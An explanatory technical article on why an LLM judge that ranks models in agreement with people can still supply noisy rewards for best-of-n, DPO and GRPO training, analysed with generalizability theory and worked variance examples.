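# Why an evaluator that ranks models well can still be a poor reward signal

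## What does a judge do when it ranks models, and what does it do when it supplies a reward?

In research on language models, a judge is a program that takes a prompt and one or more responses and returns a score or a verdict. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and costly, and because many requests to a chatbot, such as those for advice, an essay or an explanation, have no answer key. Benchmark builders run judges over thousands of responses to rank models. Developers also run them on single responses, either during training, where the score determines which behaviour the model learns, or just before an answer goes out, where it determines which response the user sees. A score used in either of these ways is called a reward. The usual evidence for a judge's quality is that it ranks models in the same order as people do. Teams often use the same judge to supply rewards, but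 it isn't obvious that agreement with people on rankings shows it will do that well.

### How a judge scores, and what people check it against

Some judges are general-purpose language models instructed to evaluate responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of this approach, with GPT-4 as the main judge. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one response and returns a number. A typical instruction, from a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise scoring, the judge receives two responses to the same prompt and names the better one or declares a tie.

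A pointwise judge may give the same score to two responses that differ only slightly. Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and its verdicts can depend on which response comes first. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and the other judges they tried did worse. They proposed asking twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only when both verdicts agree.

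Other judges are reward models, which developers train for the purpose. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard recipe. People see two responses to one prompt and pick the better, and training then adjusts the model to minimise

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

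Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, r the model's score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's. It depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. Once trained, such a model scores pointwise, meaning one response at a time. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, has reward models score each response separately and treats the one with the higher score as preferred.

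The two kinds now overlap in use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, gave a prompted judge a list of weighted criteria for each medical or scientific question and asked it whether the response met each one. The reward was the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights.

Checking whether a judge is right requires reference labels, which are verdicts from a source that people trust more. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above 3 million. Labels can also come from correctness tests, for mathematics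 and code, or from stronger models. Zhang and colleagues used the majority vote of three such models. All of these sources can be wrong. When Chiang and colleagues had experts re-label a sample of Arena votes, the experts agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%.

The simplest check on a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that it orders as the reference labels do. This figure flatters the judge, because guessing also gets some pairs right. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, an 80-question test, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human experts on 85% of pairs with ties left out and on 66% with ties included. Two random judges would agree on 50% and 33%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

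kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The corrected score is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With the chance rates above, GPT-4's figures become 0.70 and 0.49. (Cohen's version estimates chance from how often each rater gives each verdict, so a full calculation could give slightly different figures.) Human experts agreed with one another 81% and 63% of the time, which becomes 0.62 and roughly 0.45 after the same correction. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as another expert would have.

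### From scores to a leaderboard

Suppose a pointwise judge scores three models on four prompts. The numbers are invented.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.50 |
| Model B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Model C | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5.50 |

Each model answers each prompt once, and the average scores determine the ranking. Suppose the judge gave A's response to prompt 3 a 9 when it deserved a 7. Correcting this lowers A's average to 7.00, and A still comes first. Real benchmarks, with more prompts, dilute single errors much further. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, a popular automatic benchmark, as having 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

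Pairwise verdicts need a different kind of aggregation. One option is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Another is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each model a strength ξ and sets the probability that A beats B at

1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. A model with a strength 1 higher than its opponent's is expected to win about 73% of the time. Chatbot Arena fits the same formula to its human votes, so a judge's leaderboard and the human one can be computed the same way.

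The judge's ranking is then compared with the human ranking. Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that the two rankings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Both measures run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked 18 models with a dozen different judges. GPT-4o, scoring pointwise on Arena-Hard with plain averaging, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena and a Kendall's tau of 0.87. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means that GPT-4o put 143 pairs in the human order and reversed 10. Such close model-level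 agreement is a large part of why people trust judges.

### The same scores as rewards

If model A from the table becomes the policy, the usual term for the model that developers are training or whose responses they are selecting, the judge no longer scores B and C. Instead, it scores four different responses from A to prompt 1, giving them 8, 7, 7 and 6. Developers can use these scores in several ways.

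The simplest method is best-of-n selection. The policy produces n responses to one prompt, the judge scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score, which is 8 in this example. The policy doesn't change.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does change it. Someone labels one response to a prompt as preferred and another as rejected, and training makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues set up the method for human labels, but a judge can stand in for the labeller, for example by taking the top-scored response (the 8) as preferred and the bottom one (the 6) as rejected. The loss is the reward-model loss from above with a new quantity in place of the score r:

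β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen starting copy, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to that copy. The judge's scores appear nowhere in this loss. Its whole contribution is the choice of which response counts as preferred, and a pair scored 8 and 2 would enter exactly as a pair scored 8 and 6.

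Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, uses the scores themselves. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, and DeepSeek later used it at larger scale for its reasoning model R1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round into four steps: draw a group of responses to one prompt, score each, normalise the scores within the group, and update the policy. The normalised score is the advantage,

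A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. For rewards of 8, 7, 7 and 6, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the judge had given all four responses a 7, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Groups are usually larger than four. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and Zhang and colleagues used eight.

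A two-point error left the leaderboard's order unchanged, but an error of the same size can reverse the sign of an advantage in training. If the response that got an 8 deserved a 6, the correct rewards would have been 6, 7, 7 and 6, with advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1. GRPO should have made that response less likely, but the judge's error makes it the one that training encourages most. Best-of-four returns it even though it is one of the two worst responses, and DPO treats it as the preferred example. Training also averages over many prompts and updates, so one reversed sign is not a disaster. But it averages comparisons within groups, and the leaderboard check doesn't include any such comparisons.

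### What drops out of the reward

If the judge adds one point to everything model A writes, whether because A is better or because the judge favours A's style, A's leaderboard average rises by one point. In the GRPO group, all four rewards and their mean rise by one, so the advantages don't change. The best-of-four choice and the DPO pair don't change either. A uniform difference between models, which is what a leaderboard measures, therefore cancels out when the judge supplies a reward for candidates that all come from one policy.

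Rafailov and colleagues showed that two reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount set by the prompt. A judge could score every answer to an easy question three points too high, and training to the optimum would still produce the same policy. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) includes the same limit in its formal definition of a reward model, which requires higher scores to mean better responses only "for a fixed prompt".

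The Bradley-Terry formula is used both to rank models and to train reward models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that in an arena each player is a language model, whereas in reward modelling each player would have to be a single response to a single prompt. Chatbot Arena had about 8,000 votes per model in early 2024, while a single response may be compared only once.

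A leaderboard compares different models' averages over many prompts, while a reward compares one policy's responses to a single prompt. Success at ranking models doesn't guarantee that a judge is fit to supply rewards, although a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones should manage both, which is presumably why the inference feels safe. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, thinks it often isn't, and describes teams that check a judge with one overall correlation and take a decent figure as permission to optimise against it. That figure can be adequate for benchmarking even when the judge is poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt. Researchers can measure how much of a judge's score belongs to each kind of comparison with a branch of statistics called generalizability theory.

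The habit may have arisen partly because research on evaluation metrics and research on reward models developed largely apart. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traced citations between the two fields and found that fewer than 10% crossed from one to the other. Researchers have long tested machine translation metrics separately on ranking whole systems and on ranking individual outputs. Gehrmann notes that a metric that does well on one test doesn't always do well on the other, so the test should match the use. Reward-model researchers have not always drawn on that work. One group built a translation test for reward models and concluded from the hard cases that the field needed more sophisticated methods, but did not try any translation metric as a baseline. Gehrmann tried one that was three years old and small by current standards, and on hard English-to-Chinese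 pairs it picked the better translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o.

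## How does generalizability theory divide a judge's score into its sources?

Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things being tested and how much comes from the conditions of the test. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues published the first article on it in 1963, and *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) gave the full account. They had human test-takers in mind, but the same calculations work equally well when one language model writes the answers and another marks them.

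### What it adds to classical test theory

Classical test theory splits a score into a true score and a single error term. Generalizability theory, which came later, estimates each source of error separately. Suppose a student gets a low mark for an essay. The topic may not have suited her, the rater may dislike her style, or the rater may have been careless that day. The classical error term combines all three, so a school can't use it to decide whether to set more essays or hire more raters.

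*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), a teaching module, explains the method with an invented writing test. Students are the object of measurement, meaning that the school wants to measure the differences between them. Essay topics and raters are facets, meaning conditions that the school could swap for others of the same kind. The design is crossed if every rater marks every student on every topic, and nested if each topic has its own raters.

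In this example, the variance between students is 0.25, which is how much their scores would vary if each were an average over all acceptable topics and raters. Three other variance components contribute error. Some students do better on some topics than on others (0.15), raters disagree about which students are better (0.04), and some variation is unexplained (0.12). A test with three topics and two raters averages over both, which divides these components by 3, 2 and 6. The total error variance is then 0.09, and the reliability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

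Suppose the school doubles the number of topics. The classical Spearman-Brown formula, which halves all of the error, gives a reliability of 0.85. The correct figure is 0.82, because extra topics don't reduce the raters' disagreement over students.

The 0.09 is relative error, the only kind that matters for a ranking such as a leaderboard. It excludes the effects of a hard topic or a strict rater, which lower every student's score by the same amount and so don't change the order. Absolute error, which is 0.12 in Brennan's example, includes those effects because they matter when students have to reach a fixed pass mark.

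### The formula for a judged benchmark

For a benchmark, let s be a model, i a prompt, j a judge and r a rerun, meaning a repeat of the same judging call. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, writes each score as

X_sijr = μ + ν_s + ν_i + ν_j + ν_si + ν_sj + ν_ij + ν_sij + ν_r(sij)

Here μ is the overall average and each ν is a departure from it:

- ν_s is the model's general quality, ν_i the prompt's easiness and ν_j the judge's leniency.
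- ν_si is a model's particular strength or weakness on one prompt.
- ν_sj is a judge's particular liking or dislike for one model.
- ν_ij is a judge's extra leniency or strictness on one prompt.
- ν_sij is specific to one judge's view of one model on one prompt.
- ν_r(sij) is the noise between reruns.

The theory assumes that these effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

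If every model faces the same prompts and judges, then ν_i, ν_j and ν_ij move all models up or down together and drop out of the ranking. With n_i prompts, n_j judges and n_r reruns, the relative error variance is

σ²_δ = σ²_si / n_i + σ²_sj / n_j + σ²_sij / (n_i n_j) + σ²_e / (n_i n_j n_r)

where σ²_e is the variance between reruns. The generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ)

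The generalizability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the models' scores on two versions of the benchmark, each with new prompts and judges.

Researchers first run a generalizability study, or G-study, which estimates the components from one large experiment, preferably a crossed one. In a decision study, or D-study, they then put those components into the formula with different values of n_i, n_j and n_r to predict how reliable a planned benchmark would be.

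### Estimating the components

The standard method compares mean squares from the analysis of variance. In the previous section's invented table of three models, four prompts and one judge, the models' averages were 7.50, 6.75 and 5.50, which have a variance of 1.02. Multiplying this variance by four, the number of prompts behind each average, gives the mean square for models, 4.08.

Next comes the residual, the part of each score that neither the model's average nor the prompt's average explains. The squared residuals sum to 5.17. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom gives a residual mean square of 0.86. If the three models were equally good, their averages would still differ by luck, and the mean square for models would also be about 0.86. The excess over that figure, divided by the number of prompts, estimates the model variance:

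(4.08 − 0.86) / 4 = 0.81

With four prompts, the coefficient is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.86/4) = 0.79.

Larger designs need more subtractions. With several judges and one run, Brennan's formulas give the model-by-judge variance as (MS_sj − MS_sij) / n_i and the model variance as (MS_s − MS_si − MS_sj + MS_sij) / (n_i n_j), where MS is the mean square.

These subtractions can produce a negative estimate, although a variance cannot be negative. If the mean square for models had been 0.50, for example, the estimated variance would have been −0.09. This usually happens when the true variance is close to zero and the sample is small. Cronbach's group suggested recording such estimates as zero. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in a review also called *Generalizability Theory*, call this reasonable but note that it biases the results. They also describe unstable estimates as the theory's Achilles heel. The estimated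 variance of the object of measurement is usually the least stable, because it depends on the most mean squares. In simulations that they review, this estimate had large errors unless the study had at least 800 observations.

A single run also can't separate two of the components, because it gives only one score for each combination of model, prompt and judge. A surprisingly low score might reflect how the judge consistently scores that answer, or it might be noise that a second call would remove. Only reruns can distinguish the two. Anand ran every call three times. At first, 99.8% of the reruns were byte-for-byte identical because the service relaying the calls was returning stored replies. Treating those replies as new scores would have put the noise estimate at zero.

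The invented table has a bigger gap, because it contains only one judge. Anything about model A that this judge happens to score highly raises A's average, so the 0.81 is the model variance plus the model-by-judge variance. The coefficient of 0.79 therefore describes how well the ranking would hold up with new prompts and the same judge, but not with a different judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same problem with scores for individual answers. A classical reliability statistic was 0.5223 for the verdicts of a judge that got 4.72% of them wrong, and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors.

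### Why more prompts can't fix a single judge

Suppose a benchmark has one judge and the number of prompts grows without limit. Three of the four terms in the relative error have n_i in the denominator, so they shrink to zero. The model-by-judge term doesn't, and the coefficient tends to

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

This is the single-judge ceiling. With k judges, σ²_sj / k replaces σ²_sj. Anand notes that the algebra is standard and that the new part is measuring the ceiling on benchmarks people use.

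The variance components for MT-Bench show how the averaging works. Anand gives three of the figures below directly. The model-by-judge and rerun variances follow from the ceiling and the 30-prompt coefficient Anand reports.

| Component | Variance in one score | Divisor with 80 prompts, one judge, one run | Variance in the benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.044 | 1 | 0.044 |
| Model × prompt | 0.286 | 80 | 0.0036 |
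| Model × judge | 0.029 | 1 | 0.029 |
| Model × prompt × judge | 0.267 | 80 | 0.0033 |
| Rerun noise | about 0.10 | 80 | 0.0012 |

In a single score, the model-by-prompt variance is about ten times the model-by-judge variance. When scores are averaged over 80 prompts, the model-by-judge variance makes up more than three quarters of the error. The coefficient is then 0.54, and unlimited prompts would raise it only to 0.60.

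The ceiling exists only if the judge is treated as one draw from a larger pool of acceptable judges. Brennan also covers fixed facets, which are conditions that the tester will always keep the same and doesn't want to generalise beyond. If a team cares only about GPT-4's opinion, GPT-4's preferences are part of what the team wants to measure, and enough prompts will raise the coefficient to 1. Most people, though, read a leaderboard to learn which model is better, and they would be troubled if an equally good judge ranked the models differently.

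### How high the ceiling is

Anand collected about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, which were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored each answer three times from 0 to 5, using the same general instructions. Six of the judges were current models from two developers. Anand added a deliberately weak judge, an older one, and a second copy of one of the six through a different provider to see how much the choice of judges mattered.

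Three sets of prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, all popular benchmarks of open-ended requests. Anand selected the prompts in the fourth set because systems' scores on them differed widely. The last two columns give the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8, a conventional threshold, with 30 prompts and three runs.

| Prompt set | Share of variance due to the system | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
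|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.1% | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Selected prompts | 16.6% | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

On MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, more than 95% of the variation in scores is unrelated to which system is better overall. Averaging removes most of that variation, so the ceilings for current judges are still respectable. Anand treats the six-judge figures, which exclude the weak judge and the old one, as the main result because nobody would choose either of those judges.

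The figure of 25 judges for MT-Bench is high in large part because the design is limited to 30 prompts. At that size, the model-by-prompt term alone accounts for nearly nine tenths of the error that a coefficient of 0.8 allows. With the benchmark's full 80 prompts, the components above imply that about five judges would be enough. Anand recommends adding judges before prompts, but the best designs in the paper add both. For MT-Bench, the best design has 30 prompts and four judges at 120 calls, and 108 prompts and ten judges at 1,080. A single run is best at every number of calls examined.

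Some of Anand's other results are less favourable to leaderboards. Prompt configurations account for more than half of the system variance on MT-Bench (55.7%). When the model alone is the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling drops from 0.600 to 0.404 on MT-Bench and from 0.706 to 0.567 on AlpacaEval 2. Similar models are also harder to separate. Among ten current frontier models, the system's share of the variance falls to 2.8% on MT-Bench and 1.9% on the selected prompts, although it is still 15.7% on Arena-Hard. For neighbours in the true top ten, one judge gets the order wrong 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance.

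The error variance, σ²_δ, also determines the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can reliably detect, which is 1.96 √(2σ²_δ). For MT-Bench with 80 prompts and one judge, this is 0.54 points on the 5-point scale. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all smaller than this, with a median of 0.17.

Adding judges helps most when they are independent. Anand repeated the experiment with five open-weight judges and found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after correcting for the spread of each judge's scores. A panel from one family is therefore less varied than its size suggests. But mixing families didn't reduce the number of judges needed. Running the same judge through two providers was almost no different from using one judge.

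Human raters have a ceiling too, and on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, it was lower than that of automatic judges. The model-by-rater variance was 0.07 to 0.13 times the model variance for automatic judges, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers, which gives single-rater ceilings of roughly 0.88 to 0.93, 0.75 and 0.60. But automatic judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959, while Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. A preference that all the judges share, such as one for longer answers, counts as model variance in these formulas and inflates the coefficient.

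### Changing what the judge has to do

The wording of the judge's task also affects the ceiling. Anand rescored MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own template, which uses a 1–10 scale and supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the systems, prompts and judges common to both versions, the system's share of the variance rose from 4.8% to 8.4% and the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 prompts fell from 18 to 3. Changing the template adds no cost per call, so it is an easier improvement than adding judges.

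Pairwise judging gave a much higher ceiling of 0.986. Four judges compared up to 12 systems against GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, in both presentation orders. Judges who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 may still agree that it beats the other answer. Anand concludes that low ceilings are a feature of pointwise scoring rather than of automatic judging in general.

That seems plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the figure. The systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and systems that differ widely in quality are easier to rank. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 to 0.974. The uncertainty interval for the tighter estimate was 0.824 to 0.983, which includes three of the four pointwise ceilings for current judges.

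Pairwise judging also adds a facet, the order of presentation. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Anand collected 53 published win-rate comparisons, and their median improvement was 7.0 points, so a benchmark that always shows one side first can produce an order effect larger than the improvement under study. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so judging each pair in both orders works better than subtracting a constant.

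### A second estimate from CyclicJudge

In a smaller experiment for *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the prompts and judge one another. They split each model's scores into variance from prompts, from fresh answers to the same prompt, from judges, and a residual. On MT-Bench, they set the fresh-answer variance to zero for two models because the estimate was negative. The judge variance ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 on the 10-point scale. With one answer per prompt and one judge, it made up over 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score.

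That percentage overstates the problem for rankings. Because Zhu and colleagues analysed one model at a time, their judge term combines general leniency, which doesn't affect a ranking, with leniency towards that model, which does. Their table of average scores for five models and five judges lets us separate the two. The mean-square method gives a model variance of 0.44, a leniency variance of 0.34 and a model-by-judge variance of 0.33. The single-judge ceiling is then 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.33) = 0.57, close to Anand's 0.600 for nine judges. The same calculation for MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support, gives 0.74. Five models are too few for precise estimates, and self-preference adds to the disagreement. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B came last on the panel's average but tied for first when it judged itself.

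The experiment also shows the ceiling without formulas. Zhu and colleagues picked one judge at random, had it score everything, and checked whether its top model matched the whole panel's. On MT-Bench, the two differed about half the time, and going from 5 to 50 calls per prompt made no difference. The panel's top three models were within 0.14 points of one another, so small differences in scoring could change which came first.

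Their remedy is to rotate the judges, so that each answer still needs one call but every judge scores an equal share of each model's answers. Each judge's average tendency to score a model high or low then counts equally, as it would if the whole panel scored every answer. The top-ranked model differed from the whole panel's in 20% of trials with 5 calls per prompt, and in 0.2% with 50. Rotation can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares.

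### Models, items and students as the object

Anand, like Zhu and colleagues, wants to know how good a model is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) instead treats each prompt-response pair as an item and estimates the error in the average over all items. In a test with 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate and three judges, differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance of that average, and disagreement about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Severity belongs in Messing's error term because a strict judge changes the estimated share of safe responses, but it wouldn't change a ranking of the models. Messing's analysis leaves out the model-by-judge interaction, which sets Anand's ceiling.

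In educational studies, the object of measurement is usually the student. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two human raters and seven AI raters score four writing tasks by each of 30 learners of Chinese. The study's coefficients describe how well the scores separate students, although Anand groups it with Messing's as one that measures items. A reliability figure from any of these studies applies only to the object it was calculated for, and when a judge supplies a reward, the object is a single response.

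## How can the same judge be reliable about models and unreliable about responses?

In 1976 the education researchers Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal pointed out that generalizability theory works for any object of measurement, not only students. Shavelson and Webb call this the principle of symmetry. A school can use one set of exam marks to compare students, questions or examiners, and the variance components are the same each time. The choice of what to compare only determines which component counts as signal, which count as error and which drop out.

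An invented example in *Le modèle de la généralisabilité* (Bambanota Mokonzi, 2003) shows how much the choice of object can matter. Twenty adults who can't read, ten from each of two language groups, answer five questions in mental arithmetic. With the language group as the object, the coefficient is 0.65, well short of the usual threshold of 0.8 for reliability. The same variance components also give a coefficient for telling apart the adults within a group. The variance between adults is 0.088 and the error variance is 0.099 / 5 = 0.020, so the coefficient is 0.82, which is above the threshold.

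*Generalizability of High Frequency Oscillation Evaluations in the Ripple Band* does this with real data. Reviewers classified short stretches of brain recordings, and the study used one design to measure both how well their ratings separate the recordings and how well they separate strict reviewers from lenient ones.

A judge's scores have the same structure as the arithmetic test. Responses are grouped by model, as the adults are grouped by language, and judges take the place of questions. But here the imbalance can be reversed, with scores that are reliable about models and unreliable about individual responses.

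### What cancels within a group

The formula in the previous section allowed each model one response per prompt. In training, the policy gives several responses to the same prompt, so the formula needs two more terms:

- ν_k is how much better or worse response k is than that model's average response to that prompt.
- ν_kj is judge j's particular liking or dislike for that response.

Suppose one judge scores two responses from one policy to one prompt. Both scores include the policy's general quality, the prompt's easiness, the judge's leniency and every interaction among those three. Subtracting one score from the other removes all of them:

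X_1 − X_2 = (ν_1 − ν_2) + (ν_1j − ν_2j) + (e_1 − e_2)

The first bracket is the true difference between the responses, the second is the difference in how much this judge happens to like them, and the third is rerun noise. With the response as the object, the generalizability coefficient is therefore

Eρ² = σ²_k / (σ²_k + σ²_kj / n_j + σ²_e / (n_j n_r))

A benchmark builder can reduce most kinds of error by increasing the number of prompts, n_i, but adding prompts doesn't make the judge's score for any one response more accurate.

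| Source of variation | In a ranking of models | Among one policy's responses to one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model's general quality | Signal | Cancels |
| Prompt's easiness, judge's leniency, judge's leniency on one prompt | Cancel | Cancel |
| Model's strength on one prompt | Error, falls with more prompts | Cancels |
| Judge's liking for a model | Error, falls only with more judges | Cancels |
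| Judge's liking for a model on one prompt | Error, falls with more prompts or judges | Cancels |
| True differences between responses | Error, falls with more prompts | Signal |
| Judge's liking for one response | Error, falls with more prompts or judges | Error, falls only with more judges |
| Rerun noise | Error, falls with more prompts, judges or reruns | Error, falls with more judges or reruns |

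Ranking models relies on differences between their average scores, which cancel out when a reward compares responses from the same model. The reward relies on differences among those responses, which are noise in a ranking. An evaluator's success at one task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do the other.

Whether these biases cancel depends on how a team uses the scores. If the candidates come from several models, the judge's bias toward one of those models still affects the comparison. If the team keeps every response that scores above a fixed mark, the judge's leniency also affects which responses it keeps.

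Ordinary leaderboard data usually can't show how large the response-level components are. When each model answers a prompt once, an unusually good answer might mean that the model is strong on that prompt or that this particular sample happened to be good. In Anand's MT-Bench figures, the model-by-prompt variance of 0.286 combines these two effects, and the three-way variance of 0.267 combines a judge's preference for a model's work on a prompt with its preference for the particular answer. If both variances were entirely response-level, the response coefficient for one judge and one run would be 0.286 / (0.286 + 0.267 + 0.10) = 0.44. Other splits give values from 0 to 0.74.

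### A worked example

The table below uses invented variances. It omits the components that cancel in both uses and sets the judge's liking for a particular model on a particular prompt to zero.

| Component | Variance in one score | Variance in a model's average, 500 prompts and one judge | Variance among one policy's responses to one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.04 | 0.04 | cancels |
| Model × prompt | 0.10 | 0.0002 | cancels |
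| True response differences | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 0.20 |
| Model × judge | 0.005 | 0.005 | cancels |
| Response × judge, plus rerun noise | 0.60 | 0.0012 | 0.60 |

For models, the error variance is 0.0068 and the coefficient is 0.04 / 0.0468, or about 0.85, which most benchmark builders would be happy with. For responses, the coefficient is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

The square root of the coefficient is the correlation between the judge's score and true quality, here 0.5. If scores and true quality follow a normal distribution, a correlation of ρ implies a pairwise accuracy of

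1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

which gives about 67%. So a judge with a model coefficient of 0.85 picks the better of two responses from the same policy two times out of three, when guessing would manage one in two.

A much worse judge would rank models almost as reliably. If the last variance in the table doubled to 1.20, the model coefficient would fall only from 0.85 to 0.83, while the response coefficient would fall from 0.25 to 0.14. A team that compared the two judges only by their rankings would have almost no reason to prefer the better one.

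Averaging twelve judges with independent errors would cut the error variance from 0.60 to 0.05 and raise the response coefficient to 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. But that would take twelve calls for every response in training, and real judges share some of their errors. If 0.15 of the 0.60 were error shared by all twelve judges, averaging would leave an error variance of 0.15 + 0.45/12 = 0.19, and the squared correlation with true quality would be only 0.52. The generalizability coefficient for the same panel would be 0.90, because it counts the shared error as signal.

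Rerunning the same judge is simpler, but it removes only rerun noise. If rerun noise made up 0.15 of the 0.60, unlimited reruns would raise the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.31. Rerun noise can be larger. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, scored responses to 29 questions in 50 trials, and rerun noise made up 44.7% of the variance. The other 55.3% was variance between questions. Some of that presumably came from differences in question difficulty, which would cancel within a group, so noise might well make up a larger share of the variance there.

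The 0.25 also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. If the policy's answers became more alike and their true variance fell from 0.20 to 0.05, the coefficient would drop to 0.08 and pairwise accuracy to 59%, even with the same judge. Zhu makes the general point that a reliability statistic can describe the set of responses while appearing to describe the judge. A team should therefore measure reliability on responses from the policy it means to train, since a more varied set would give a higher figure.

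### How weak verdicts add up to a good ranking

The same thing happens with votes, and it's easier to see there. Suppose people prefer model A's response to model B's on 60% of prompts, and a judge agrees with them 65% of the time, whichever model they prefer. The judge then picks A in

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53

of its verdicts. The judge's errors have shrunk A's lead from 20 points to 6, but A is still ahead. With 100 prompts, the judge would put A first about 73% of the time. With 500 prompts the figure is 91%, and with 2,000 it is over 99%. The judge is still wrong on 35% of prompts. When a user is waiting for one answer and the judge has to choose between two candidates, the other 1,999 prompts are no help.

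Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove a similar result for pointwise judges that only pass or fail each response. If the judge does better than chance and makes errors at the same rates for every model, enough prompts will recover the true ranking. For example, a judge might pass 60% of good responses and 40% of bad ones. A model with 70% good responses would get a pass rate of 54%, and a model with 60% good responses would get 52%, so the judge would rank the two models correctly despite misjudging 40% of responses.

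If the two error rates aren't equal, the judge can rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge in the voting example agrees with people 55% of the time when they prefer A and 80% of the time when they prefer B. Overall agreement is still 65%, but A now wins only 41% of verdicts, and adding prompts would make the wrong ranking more certain.

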